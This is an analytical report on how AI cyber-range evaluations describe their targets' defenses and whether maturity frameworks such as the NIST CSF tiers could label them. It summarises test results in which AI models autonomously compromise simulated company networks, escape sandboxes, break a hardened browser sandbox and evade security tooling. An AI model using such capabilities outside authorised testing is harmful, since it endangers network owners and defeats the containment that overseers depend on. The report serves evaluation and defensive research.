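# Mapping cyber-range defenses to established security maturity frameworks

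## What is a cyber range, and why does its level of defense need a label?

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people can test attacks or defenses without touching a live system. According to Finio and Downie's IBM explainer, *What is a cyber range?*, the main early users were armed forces and government agencies, and companies and universities now train security staff on ranges too. More recently, evaluators have begun using ranges to test how well an AI model can break into a network on its own.

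The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came to ranges from capture-the-flag tasks, a simpler kind of test in which the model has to find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server and a script can check the answer. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute wanted more than these tasks, which usually consist of a handful of Linux containers, all visible to one another, and rarely include good monitoring. For its ranges, AISI runs virtual machines (complete simulated computers) on its own physical servers, which lets it include Windows, put firewalls between parts of the network and install real security tools.

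### How a test runs

The evaluator starts with a network. AISI's range The Last Ones, for example, imitates a company's office network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the range has about 20 machines in four subnets (sections of a network, which here group machines by location or purpose).

In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with some access already gained because, as Ghanem put it, there are many ways to get it and the interesting part is what an agent can do afterwards. On Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range to date, the agent started with a Linux machine connected to the network but no account in the company's Windows system, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A program called a scaffold keeps passing the model's commands to the agent's machine and returning the output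 until the agent reaches the goal or the run ends. The goal is a state of the network that the evaluator can check, which on Zero Energy was administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division.

Each attempt has a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The size of the budget affects the result. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving when it hit the limit, and that AISI expected more tokens to help further.

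Models act differently from one attempt to the next, so the evaluator repeats the run, often ten times, and reports how many attempts reached the goal. If the designers built a route to the goal into the range, called a planted path, the evaluator can also count the steps completed. On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, Claude Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The step count gives partial credit, but AISI cautions that it does not show whether an agent stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. Zero Energy has no planted path, and the main published figures for it are completed runs, hours and dollars.

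Most of this description consists of numbers and short facts, but evaluators rely much more on adjectives to describe the defenses, usually with a list of what the range lacks.

### The four parts of defensive posture

These adjectives describe what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as *security posture*, the security status of an enterprise's networks, information and systems. That status depends on the people, hardware, software and policies in place, and on the ability to manage the defense and react as the situation changes. NIST also lists kinds of protective measure, including prevention, detection, recovery and correction. Hardening, detection, response and governance are enough to describe a range's posture. Only what runs during the test counts toward each of these four parts.

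Hardening removes weaknesses before an attack. It includes patching, configuring systems securely, dividing the network into zones, and limiting what each account may do. On a Windows network, much of this work concerns Active Directory, Microsoft's central register of users, machines and permissions. When an employee logs in, Active Directory checks the password and determines the account's groups and permissions. Whoever administers the register can control the machines enrolled in it, so an attacker who takes it over largely controls the network.

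Detection means noticing an intrusion. Machines keep logs of who logged in, which programs started and which connections they opened. A log collection system gathers these logs in one place, and alerting rules flag suspicious patterns in them. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each machine that records activity, raises alerts and can block a program or cut the machine off from the network. EDR can therefore also be part of response, depending on how the evaluator configures it. EDR that only raises alerts is a much weaker defense than the same product with blocking switched on.

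Response is the action taken after an alert, such as isolating a machine, disabling an account or resetting passwords. In a company, the security operations center (SOC), a human or automated team, watches alerts and responds to them. A range has an active defender if a person or an AI agent can respond in these ways while the test runs.

Governance covers the decisions behind the other three parts, such as who owns each server, how quickly staff must apply patches, and who may approve an exception. It fits a range badly because the company is fictional and has no staff, and an engineer set the patch level once. A patching policy cannot stop an agent halfway through a 15-hour run. Real companies need such a policy because their networks become less secure over months without one, while a range stays roughly as its builders left it.

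A network can have strong defenses of one kind and none of another. Zero Energy had a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated endpoint protection, but Help Net Security notes that it had no security operations center (SOC) and no human or AI incident response. "Hardened" fairly describes that network's preventive defenses, but a reader can't tell from the word whether anyone was monitoring for attacks or responding to them.

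### One network, four sets of defenses

An invented example shows how much can depend on a range's level of defense. Suppose a range imitates an accounting firm with nine desktops, a mail server, a file server and a server that holds clients' tax records. The agent starts on the receptionist's desktop with an ordinary account, and its goal is to copy one tax record. Only the defenses change, while the model, the scaffold, the token budget and the layout of the machines stay the same.

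| Version of the network | Defenses | Attempts that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | One administrator password for every machine; no monitoring | 9 of 10 |
| Unwatched | As bare, plus central logs and EDR in alert-only mode; nobody reads the alerts | 9 of 10 |
| Watched | As unwatched, plus an analyst who isolates a machine within ten minutes of a serious alert | 1 of 10 |
| Locked down | A different administrator password on each machine; the tax server accepts connections from two desktops only; no monitoring | 2 of 10 |

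An evaluator who ran only the bare version would report that the model nearly always breaks into a small firm, while one who ran only the watched version would report that it nearly always fails, and each would be right about the network they tested.

The unwatched version has more security products than the bare one but the same result, because no one acts on the alerts. A label that counted installed tools would still rank it higher. The watched and locked-down versions look equally strong, since ten attempts are too few to tell 1 success from 2, but they stop the agent for different reasons. A later model that attracts less attention would probably get past the analyst in the watched version first, while one that is better at finding unknown flaws would probably get through the locked-down version first. This is a reason to want a label that keeps the parts of security posture separate,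 or at least to be wary of one that merges them into a single grade.

### What a label would be for

A label briefly describes a range's defenses in the terms of a published framework. It could let researchers compare results from different laboratories, relate those results to real organizations, and recognize when a range has become too easy.

Two reports on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show the need for comparison. AISI reported in December 2026 that the model had compromised a "hardened" enterprise network in every completed run. The security company Irregular also tested the model, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model's capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". These findings may well be compatible, because the targets could have differed in any of the four parts of posture or in something else, but the word "hardened" alone is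 not enough to tell. Usage also varies within a single organization. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the networks in its ranges, including The Last Ones, as "undefended", while AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls The Last Ones "weakly defended", which would make it a different test.

Policymakers and companies mostly care about the second job. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, and that the test is no evidence that a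 model could evade a capable security operations team. Haigh was drawing on what the NCSC commonly finds in organizations. Estimating the share of vulnerable networks would require describing the range and the organizations in the same terms.

The best argument for borrowing an established framework instead of inventing a scale for ranges is that organizations already assess themselves against these frameworks, so the organizations' side of any comparison with a range is already partly done. This argument only works if a framework written for organizations is still meaningful when an evaluator applies it to twenty virtual machines, which is far from obvious.

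AISI warned in April 2026 that environments without defenses would soon stop separating the most capable models from one another. Harder ranges can also become too easy quickly. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range did separate the two newest OpenAI models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, but it distinguishes the two that succeeded only by time and cost.

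A label that covered each part of posture would let an evaluator see which defenses the models had overcome and which the range had never included. The obvious gap in Zero Energy is response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues more generally that evaluations should move beyond passive vulnerable systems to environments with active defenders. AISI has said it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

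### Posture, difficulty and realism

Two other properties of a range are easy to mistake for defensive posture.

Difficulty is the amount of skill and work that the attack task demands. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. A designer could double that time without adding any defenses, for instance by making the planted path longer or hiding a necessary clue among thousands of irrelevant files. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a way to score the difficulty of a whole multi-stage attack scenario instead of its individual tasks. Defenses usually make a task harder, so posture and difficulty tend to rise together, but a solved range with a high difficulty score may still have had no monitoring.

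Some facts about a range affect both its security posture and the length of the task. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router on Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. The mistake weakened the network's separation, which is part of its posture, and shortened the task by giving the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A label based on the design documents would not have reflected this mistake.

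Realism, which researchers also call fidelity, is how closely a range matches real systems. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (2023) treats it as one of several attributes of a range, along with the kind of network it imitates and how many people can use it at once. A faithful copy of a neglected company network would be very realistic but poorly defended. Zero Energy has strong preventive controls but is less realistic. It is small, runs entirely on the company's own premises, and has no cloud identity provider, real users or clutter from old systems. AISI itself calls a fully on-premises network unusual today.

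Realism still affects how useful a label is, especially for detection. CyberDefenders' *What is a Cyber Range?*, a training company's guide, warns that synthetic data without noise prepares analysts for a world that does not exist. The same concern applies to AI tests, because almost any activity is suspicious on a network with no employees. A SOC would detect attacks more easily there than in a busy office, even with identical tools and rules.

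### The candidate frameworks

Trainers already use some security frameworks on ranges. Finio and Downie mention the NIST Cybersecurity Framework as a guide for exercises and MITRE ATT&CK as a source of realistic attacks. Grading the range's own defenses is a different use, and these are the main candidates for it:

- NIST Cybersecurity Framework tiers: four grades for how rigorously an organization governs and manages its cybersecurity risk.
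- CIS Controls implementation groups: three cumulative sets of safeguards from the Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit, starting with a basic set for organizations with few resources.
- MITRE ATT&CK detection coverage: the share of a stated set of attacker techniques, drawn from a public catalog, that a network's monitoring would detect.
- The Essential Eight: eight protective strategies from the Australian government, with maturity levels that correspond to increasingly capable attackers.
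- Cyber Essentials: a UK certification scheme for basic protection against common online threats.

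## How do published AI cyber evaluations describe the defenses they test against?

Evaluators mostly describe a target's defenses by listing the ones it lacks. Government testers, AI developers and security companies all published accounts of AI attack tests in 2026, but none of the main accounts uses a candidate framework to grade the defenses. Anyone who wants to label these targets has to rely on short phrases, most of which the evaluators wrote as caveats about a result.

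### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In spring 2026 AISI tested models on two ranges. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In April AISI described a somewhat different endpoint, "full network takeover". The second range, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system (the computers that run physical machinery), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

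AISI's main statement about the defenses, published with its April results for Claude Mythos Preview, is that both ranges lacked active defenders, "defensive tooling", and any penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts.

The lack of a penalty for setting off alerts is a feature of the scoring, not of the range's defenses. A range could have excellent alerting and still impose no penalty if the evaluator only checks whether the agent reached the goal. An agent that sets off hundreds of alerts on the way then scores the same as one that sets off none, so the results don't measure stealth.

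"Defensive tooling" is harder to interpret. It almost certainly includes EDR, but it may or may not include central logs or firewalls between the range's four subnets. AISI's posts describe the networks as vulnerable but don't list patch levels or account permissions. They refer readers to a separate technical paper for a fuller description.

The scores on these ranges rose within weeks, and AISI reported no change to the networks. In April, Mythos Preview never solved Cooling Tower. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that no other model had solved Cooling Tower in any of 10 attempts at that point.

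Cooling Tower was harder than The Last Ones, even though it has less than a quarter of the steps and AISI described the defenses of both in the same words. A label based on those words would be identical for the two ranges, so a reader couldn't use it to judge which one a model was more likely to solve. The April failure on Cooling Tower also wasn't good evidence about industrial equipment, because AISI noted that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections.

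In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) repeats the three absences and adds that The Last Ones "contains an intentional attack path". Kimi K3 solved the range in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. The assessment describes the range without reference to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, even though CAISI is part of NIST and the assessment is on NIST's website.

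AISI carefully limited what it concluded from the April result. It inferred that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once someone had given it network access. It added that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. But the person responsible for a real company's network can't tell from this wording whether theirs counts as weakly defended.

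AISI avoided the problem in a separate experiment, also from July 2026, by running several frontier models against a staging environment, a working copy of a live system that engineers use to try out changes. AISI wrote that the copy's detection systems and defenses "exactly mirror" those of the live system, and every model found something worth patching. The people who run the live system don't need a label for these defenses, because the test target has the same ones as their own system. Outsiders learn very little from AISI's description unless AISI also tells them what the defenses are.

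### Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to report its tests and safety findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a short section on cyber tests by external partners. The section names neither the tester nor the ranges, but they are very probably AISI's two. The model was the first to solve a simulated corporate network and failed on a range that simulated industrial technology, which matches AISI's April results. (The card puts the expert time for the corporate range at "over 10 hours", while AISI's estimate is 20.)

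Anthropic gave more detail about hardening than AISI did in its posts. The builders of the ranges included weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. An assessor could use this list, since most frameworks have safeguards for patching, configuration and passwords. But the list doesn't show how widespread the weaknesses were, because it would fit a range with one unpatched server among 20 machines as well as a range where all 20 were unpatched.

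The card's description of monitoring and response is more confusing. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack small company networks with a "weak security posture", and its examples were "no active defences, minimal security monitoring, and slow response capabilities". But AISI's ranges had nobody responding to attacks, even slowly. The examples most likely describe the real networks to which Anthropic extended the result, not the ranges. In that case Anthropic went a little beyond the evidence. Even a slow security team would have some time to notice an attack that would take an expert 10 or 20 hours, and the test didn't measure what happens when they do.

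The same section comes close to comparing two levels of hardening. The external testers also placed Mythos Preview in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from the rest of the machine. The model was very good at escaping through known vulnerabilities or misconfigurations. In a harder test, with "a properly configured sandbox with modern patches", it found no new way out. The second test may have differed in other ways too, and a sandbox isn't a company network. Still, the description names two preventive measures, proper configuration and modern patches, that a reader can look for in an established framework.

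Later cards rely largely on other organizations' targets. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers five capability evaluations plus range tests by AISI. Four of the five evaluations concern software flaws: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and a test on the Firefox 147 browser. The fifth, CyScenarioBench, comes from Irregular and simulates whole attacks. *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital that quotes the Opus 5 card, reports that AISI used three ranges and that Opus 5 solved The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

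Evaluators describe defenses much more exactly when the target is a single program. According to Epoch AI, ExploitBench enables the standard security mitigations (protections built into software that make its flaws harder to exploit), while ExploitGym disables them. Anthropic disclosed that its Firefox 147 test left out the browser's process sandbox and other layers of protection. Another laboratory could reproduce these settings. A network has far more settings, spread over many machines, so its evaluators would need an agreed list to report against. Several of the candidate frameworks contain such a list.

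### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's wording has larger consequences, because the company decides how to handle a model partly on the basis of it. Its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023, sets out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level requires. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

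- It can find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits, at all levels of severity and without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against "hardened targets", given only a high-level goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Both posts quote the two conditions, but neither defines "hardened". On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) instead used "well-protected systems", which is easier to read but no more exact.

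The evidence in the September 1 post mostly concerns individual pieces of software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws it tests during training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In OpenAI's "expert-led assessments", the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

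This supports the first condition reasonably well, though one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, even if the benchmark results help. The condition also requires the model to work without human intervention, and "expert-led" doesn't specify how much the experts steered it. They may only have designed the test and judged the output. The second condition is about whole attacks. None of the examples in the post is a defended network, but OpenAI didn't need one because meeting either condition is enough.

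OpenAI's standard involves different defenses from those a network test would cover. A browser's protections work automatically inside one program, while a company's also include the separation between its departments, its administrators' habits and the people who watch its alerts. OpenAI's standard is not necessarily easier, though. Attackers and researchers have spent decades looking for flaws in major browsers and operating systems, and breaking one may take more skill than getting through a neglected office network.

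OpenAI also has 15 internal cyber ranges, which Epoch AI describes, using OpenAI's definition, as emulated networks with "vulnerabilities, misconfigurations, and weaknesses that are likely to be seen in the wild". OpenAI counts a range as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds only 20% of the time would pass about 97% of the time. A real intruder who failed 15 times before succeeding would give defenders 15 chances to notice, so a pass under this rule is most informative about unmonitored targets.

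### Irregular's FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on two very different kinds of target. One, FrontierCyber, consists of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets an objective that the evaluator can verify, and Irregular plants no flaw for it to find. Astra solved 86 challenges, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in Elite, the most difficult group. Irregular reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets" in these tests.

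The natural reading is that the fully hardened targets were the Elite challenges. Irregular did not say so, and it groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, not by their defenses. The predictions were also not very accurate for these models:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

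Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A challenge's difficulty group is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was for the model, and an even poorer measure of how well protected the target was.

Irregular's case studies are more informative because they name particular defenses. In one, Astra found a flaw in the latest release of a widely used database system and used it to run its own code on the server. In another, it ran code through a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox and noted that a full attack would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. In a third, on an up-to-date mobile device, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. A label needs details like these, including whether the software was the latest release and whether the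 sandbox was disabled.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is closer to a cyber range. It describes simulated company networks with misconfigurations, legacy systems and simulated employees whose security awareness varies with their role. It also describes "defensive monitoring tools that respond to attacker actions with operationally plausible behavior", which is a stronger claim about response than AISI, Anthropic or OpenAI made for the targets described above. Astra averaged 59% on this benchmark, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once.

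The 59% is hard to interpret because "respond" could mean anything from recording an alert to cutting off a machine within seconds. A separate Irregular suite provides weak evidence that monitoring might still matter a lot. On short tasks in evasion, presumably the skill of getting past security tools, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. They differed much more on finding and exploiting flaws, where Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%.

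Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro also includes a score of 0% on a third-party cyber benchmark, which Epoch AI identifies as Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Meta reported 0% on it for Muse Spark, and Anthropic reported 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5. Irregular told Epoch AI that the scores are comparable between laboratories. Four developers have published results against the same simulated defenses, so a single label from Irregular describing those defenses would improve all four sets.

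### What the descriptions leave out

The table shows what the evaluators' accounts contain. The row for Claude Mythos Preview's external tests probably covers the same two ranges as the rows above it, but it follows Anthropic's description. "Not stated" means the account gives no information on the point.

| Target | Patching and configuration | EDR | Logging | Who responds | Penalty for detection | Starting position | Planted path | Maturity framework cited |
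|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | "Vulnerable"; no versions | None, if "defensive tooling" includes it | Not stated | Nobody | None | Access to the network | Yes, 32 steps | None |
| Cooling Tower | "Vulnerable"; no versions | None, if "defensive tooling" includes it | Not stated | Nobody | None | Access to the network | Yes, 7 steps | None |
| External ranges for Claude Mythos Preview | Outdated software, configuration errors, reused credentials | None, if "defensive tooling" includes it | Unclear | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, linked weaknesses | None |
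| Browser and operating system for GPT-6 Astra | "Hardened"; no settings | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A file that the browser opens; an ordinary user account | No | None |
| FrontierCyber | Current products; sandbox off in one case | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Varies | No | None |
| CyScenarioBench | Some misconfigurations and legacy systems | Monitoring tools of unstated type | Not stated | The monitoring tools | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, with branches | None |

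Fifteen of the 48 cells read "Not stated". The logging column is the least informative, because no account specifies which events the target recorded. Only AISI's two ranges have a clear entry for penalties. Some of the gaps are harmless. A browser on a test machine has no security team, so asking who responds makes little sense for that row or for much of FrontierCyber. The gaps matter more for CyScenarioBench and the external ranges, which are meant to represent organizations.

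As the last column shows, none of these accounts cites a maturity framework for the target's defenses. AISI's April post mentions Cyber Essentials, but only as advice to organizations on protecting themselves. AISI did not assess The Last Ones against the scheme, although Cyber Essentials would have been a natural place to start.

The marketing for at least one commercial range mentions security frameworks. The training company Hack The Box launched a range for AI agents in December 2025. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) lists MITRE ATT&CK, NIST/NICE and the OWASP Top 10 as frameworks for benchmarking the performance of humans and AI systems there. NICE is a catalog of cybersecurity jobs and skills, and the OWASP Top 10 is a list of common web application risks. None of the three is a maturity framework, and Hack The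 Box uses them to grade the test-takers rather than the network.

Evaluators have a reasonable motive for leaving out some details. If a description of a range is precise enough, a later model may learn the range from its training data, and the range then stops measuring anything useful. Irregular keeps its scenarios private for this reason. But a label can describe the defenses in useful detail without revealing the route to the goal, as in "All servers have current patches, EDR is in alert-only mode, and nobody reads the alerts."

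### Different uses of "hardened"

OpenAI's browser and operating system are a third kind of "hardened" target, different from AISI's and Irregular's. Astra succeeded against OpenAI's targets and AISI's network but not against Irregular's "fully hardened" targets, so on a quick reading Irregular's results could seem to contradict the others.

OpenAI applied the word to single products, presumably with their built-in protections switched on. Irregular may have meant something similar, since FrontierCyber also consists of real products. If so, the two disagree about the same kind of target, and only the word "fully" can explain the difference. It might refer to settings beyond the manufacturer's defaults, or to the Elite challenges. But Irregular's sentence comes at the end of a report on all three of its test suites, so it could also cover the simulated networks in CyScenarioBench.

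OpenAI also used the word much more broadly in the same September post, when it described pausing some training after a security incident to "harden" its training infrastructure. This hardening included isolation, network controls, more monitoring, and changes to how it trains its models to behave. OpenAI's account of the browser test, by contrast, gives no indication that anyone was monitoring the browser.

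AISI uses "hardened" most narrowly with respect to monitoring and response. In April it described its planned ranges as "hardened and defended", which suggests that a network can be hardened without being defended. Zero Energy, where no one responded to alerts, was largely such a network. Peter Haigh of the NCSC then warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise "any hardened organization". He presumably meant organizations that also have a working security team, which would be another meaning of the word.

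All three results could still be true. Astra may be able to break a browser with its sandbox on and get through a well-configured network that nobody is watching, yet fail against the defenses Irregular had in mind. Irregular could briefly clarify whether it meant a product with unusually strict settings or a network with active monitoring, which makes a large difference to what a company should do next.

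## Can NIST Cybersecurity Framework tiers rate a test environment?

A NIST Tier describes how rigorously an organization manages its cybersecurity risk. Tiers can't rate a cyber range directly because a range has no organization to assess. But the framework also lists security outcomes, and an evaluator can check many of them on a range.

### The framework's outcomes and Profiles

NIST (2024) wrote version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) for organizations of any size or sector. US federal agencies must use the framework, but most other users adopt it voluntarily, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its main component is the Core, a list of outcomes under six headings called Functions:

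- Govern: the organization sets its risk strategy, roles and policies, and oversees them.
- Identify: it knows its assets, suppliers and risks.
- Protect: it uses safeguards to prevent attacks or limit their damage.
- Detect: it finds and analyzes possible attacks.
- Respond: it acts on the incidents it has detected.
- Recover: it restores what an incident damaged.

Each Function contains categories, and each category contains subcategories, which are the individual outcomes. Under Protect, for example, the category Platform Security includes subcategory PR.PS-04, which is met when systems generate log records and make them available for monitoring. The Core has 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Govern is the largest Function, with 31 subcategories, while Protect has 22, Respond 13 and Detect 11.

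The framework's outcomes are broad because NIST lets each organization decide how to achieve them. PR.PS-04, for example, doesn't specify which events to log or how long to keep the records.

A Profile describes an organization's posture in terms of these outcomes. A Current Profile records which outcomes the organization achieves now and to what extent, and a Target Profile records the ones it wants to achieve. An organization can write several Profiles with different scopes, such as one for the whole company and another for protecting its financial systems against ransomware.

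### The four Tiers

The Tiers are separate from the outcomes. They range from improvised responses at Tier 1 to continuous improvement at Tier 4. The table summarizes NIST's criteria and marks those an assessor could observe on a cyber range.

| Subject | Tier 1: Partial | Tier 2: Risk Informed | Tier 3: Repeatable | Tier 4: Adaptive | Visible on a range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and policy | Improvised | Management approves practices, but perhaps not as organization-wide policy | Formal policies, in force as intended and under review | Policies address potential events; leaders link cyber risk to business goals | Partly, at Tier 3 |
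| Priorities and money | No formal basis | Goals, threats or business needs guide priorities | Regular updates as needs and threats change | Budget reflects current and predicted risk | No |
| Awareness | Limited | Some awareness, but no organization-wide approach | Organization-wide approach; executives discuss risk regularly | Part of the organization's culture | No |
| Sharing of information | Possibly no process | Informal | Routine | Constant, including with authorized outsiders | No |
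| Suppliers | Generally unaware of the risks | Aware, but acts inconsistently | Formal action, such as written agreements | Acts on real-time or near real-time information | No |
| Day-to-day practice | Irregular, case by case | Risk assessments happen but usually not on a repeatable basis | Skilled staff; consistent monitoring of risks to assets | Continuous awareness of network activity; timely response to new threats | Partly, at Tiers 3 and 4 |

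NIST's full criteria contain 38 sentences. On a generous reading, a range could provide partial evidence for five of them. At Tier 3, an assessor could compare the range's settings with a written policy (if the builders wrote one), check what the monitoring covers, and judge the skill of an active defender. At Tier 4, live monitoring would provide some evidence of continuous awareness, and an active defender's speed some evidence of timely response. A range with no active defender, such as Zero Energy, could provide evidence for only three of the five.

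None of the 13 sentences describing Tiers 1 and 2 refers to something a range could clearly show. Uneven patching might hint at the irregular practice of Tier 1, but a designer could equally have left some systems unpatched to create an attack path. This is a problem for evaluators because many published ranges imitate poorly defended companies, which presumably tend to be in the lower Tiers.

Leaving out the governance criteria doesn't solve the problem. In a short guide to the Tiers, NIST (2024) lets an organization use only the governance half or only the management half of the descriptions. The management half has 23 of the 38 sentences, but these are also mostly about executives, suppliers and the flow of information between departments. Only three of the five partly visible criteria are in that half.

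### Are the Tiers maturity levels?

For years NIST's answer was no. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Framework Components*, last updated in 2016, said the Tiers were meant to help an organization judge whether it had integrated cybersecurity into its wider risk management well enough for its circumstances. Version 1.1 of the framework, NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018), encouraged Tier 1 organizations to consider moving up but added that "Tiers do not represent maturity levels". It also defined success as achieving the outcomes in the Target Profile, not reaching a particular Tier.

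Many organizations used the Tiers to measure maturity anyway. NIST's *CSF 2.0 Concept Paper*, from January 2023, acknowledged this and promised to explain better how the Tiers relate to maturity models. NIST also said that version 2.0 would not include its own maturity model. Ali (2023), who reviewed the later draft, suggested renaming the Tiers "maturity levels or maturity tiers".

NIST kept the old name but dropped the disclaimer that Tiers are not maturity levels. Neither Version 2.0 nor the current *Frequently Asked Questions*, which NIST updated in August 2026, states whether they are. A company that treats its Tier as a maturity level therefore no longer contradicts the framework's text.

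This makes little difference to a range, because the criteria are the same under either name. A higher Tier isn't always better, since NIST encourages organizations to move up when their risks or legal duties are greater, or when the benefits justify the cost. A small company with little to lose might sensibly stay at Tier 2.

### Is it a category error to give a range a Tier?

NIST Cybersecurity Framework tiers don't seem to apply to a cyber range. Tier 2, for example, is partly defined by what management has approved and how staff share information, and a range has neither management nor staff. Neither Tier 2 nor Tier 3 would be a correct rating for it.

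An assessor can't always infer the Tier from the machines, even if good management leaves traces in a network. Two accounting firms could have identical networks on the same day, though one has patched its machines on schedule for years, under a policy that its partners review, and the other neglected its machines until last week, when it hired a contractor to fix everything. The first could be at Tier 3 and the second is probably at Tier 1, but an attacker would face the same defenses at both that day.

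A high tier also doesn't guarantee strong defenses. The framework allows organizations to accept risks, so executives at a Tier 3 company may study the danger of an unpatched server and decide to keep it. Another Tier 3 company may have replaced the same kind of server. Both companies follow a rigorous process, but the first is much easier to break into.

Tests are also too short to show maturity over time. In comments on the planned update, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) argued that maturity should reflect improvement in people, process and technology, and that organizations should implement, manage and measure it consistently. A range mostly has only the technology, and a test that lasts hours can't show whether a practice would continue through a year of staff turnover and budget cuts.

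The best reply is that an evaluator could build a range to reproduce the technical state typical of a Tier 2 organization, without claiming that the range itself has a Tier. Engineers learn something about people by crashing a dummy with the height and weight of an average man. Similarly, a range could have the patching delays, administrator accounts and monitoring of an average Tier 2 company.

This reply avoids the category error, because "built to resemble the networks of Tier 2 organizations" is a claim that could be true or false. But to support that claim, someone would first have to measure the networks of many Tier 2 companies.

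### Is there data linking Tiers to technical states?

For a Tier label to be informative, the measurements would have to show that networks differ more between Tiers than within them. Suppose the typical Tier 2 company installs patches after 40 days and the typical Tier 3 company after 25, but companies in both groups vary from 5 days to 200. A range with software 40 days behind on patches would match the typical Tier 2 company, but it would also resemble many Tier 3 companies.

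Neither NIST's framework nor its guide to the Tiers links a Tier to a patching delay, a proportion of accounts with multi-factor authentication, or any other technical measurement.

Outside researchers could collect the data, but they would have trouble establishing which organizations are at Tier 2. NIST offers no certification for the framework and plans no program to check conformity, so there is no official list of Tier 2 organizations to sample. According to NIST's guide, leadership generally selects the Tier the organization should meet, after considering its threats, legal duties, goals and resources. A reported Tier can therefore be a target the organization has set instead of a measurement of its current practices.

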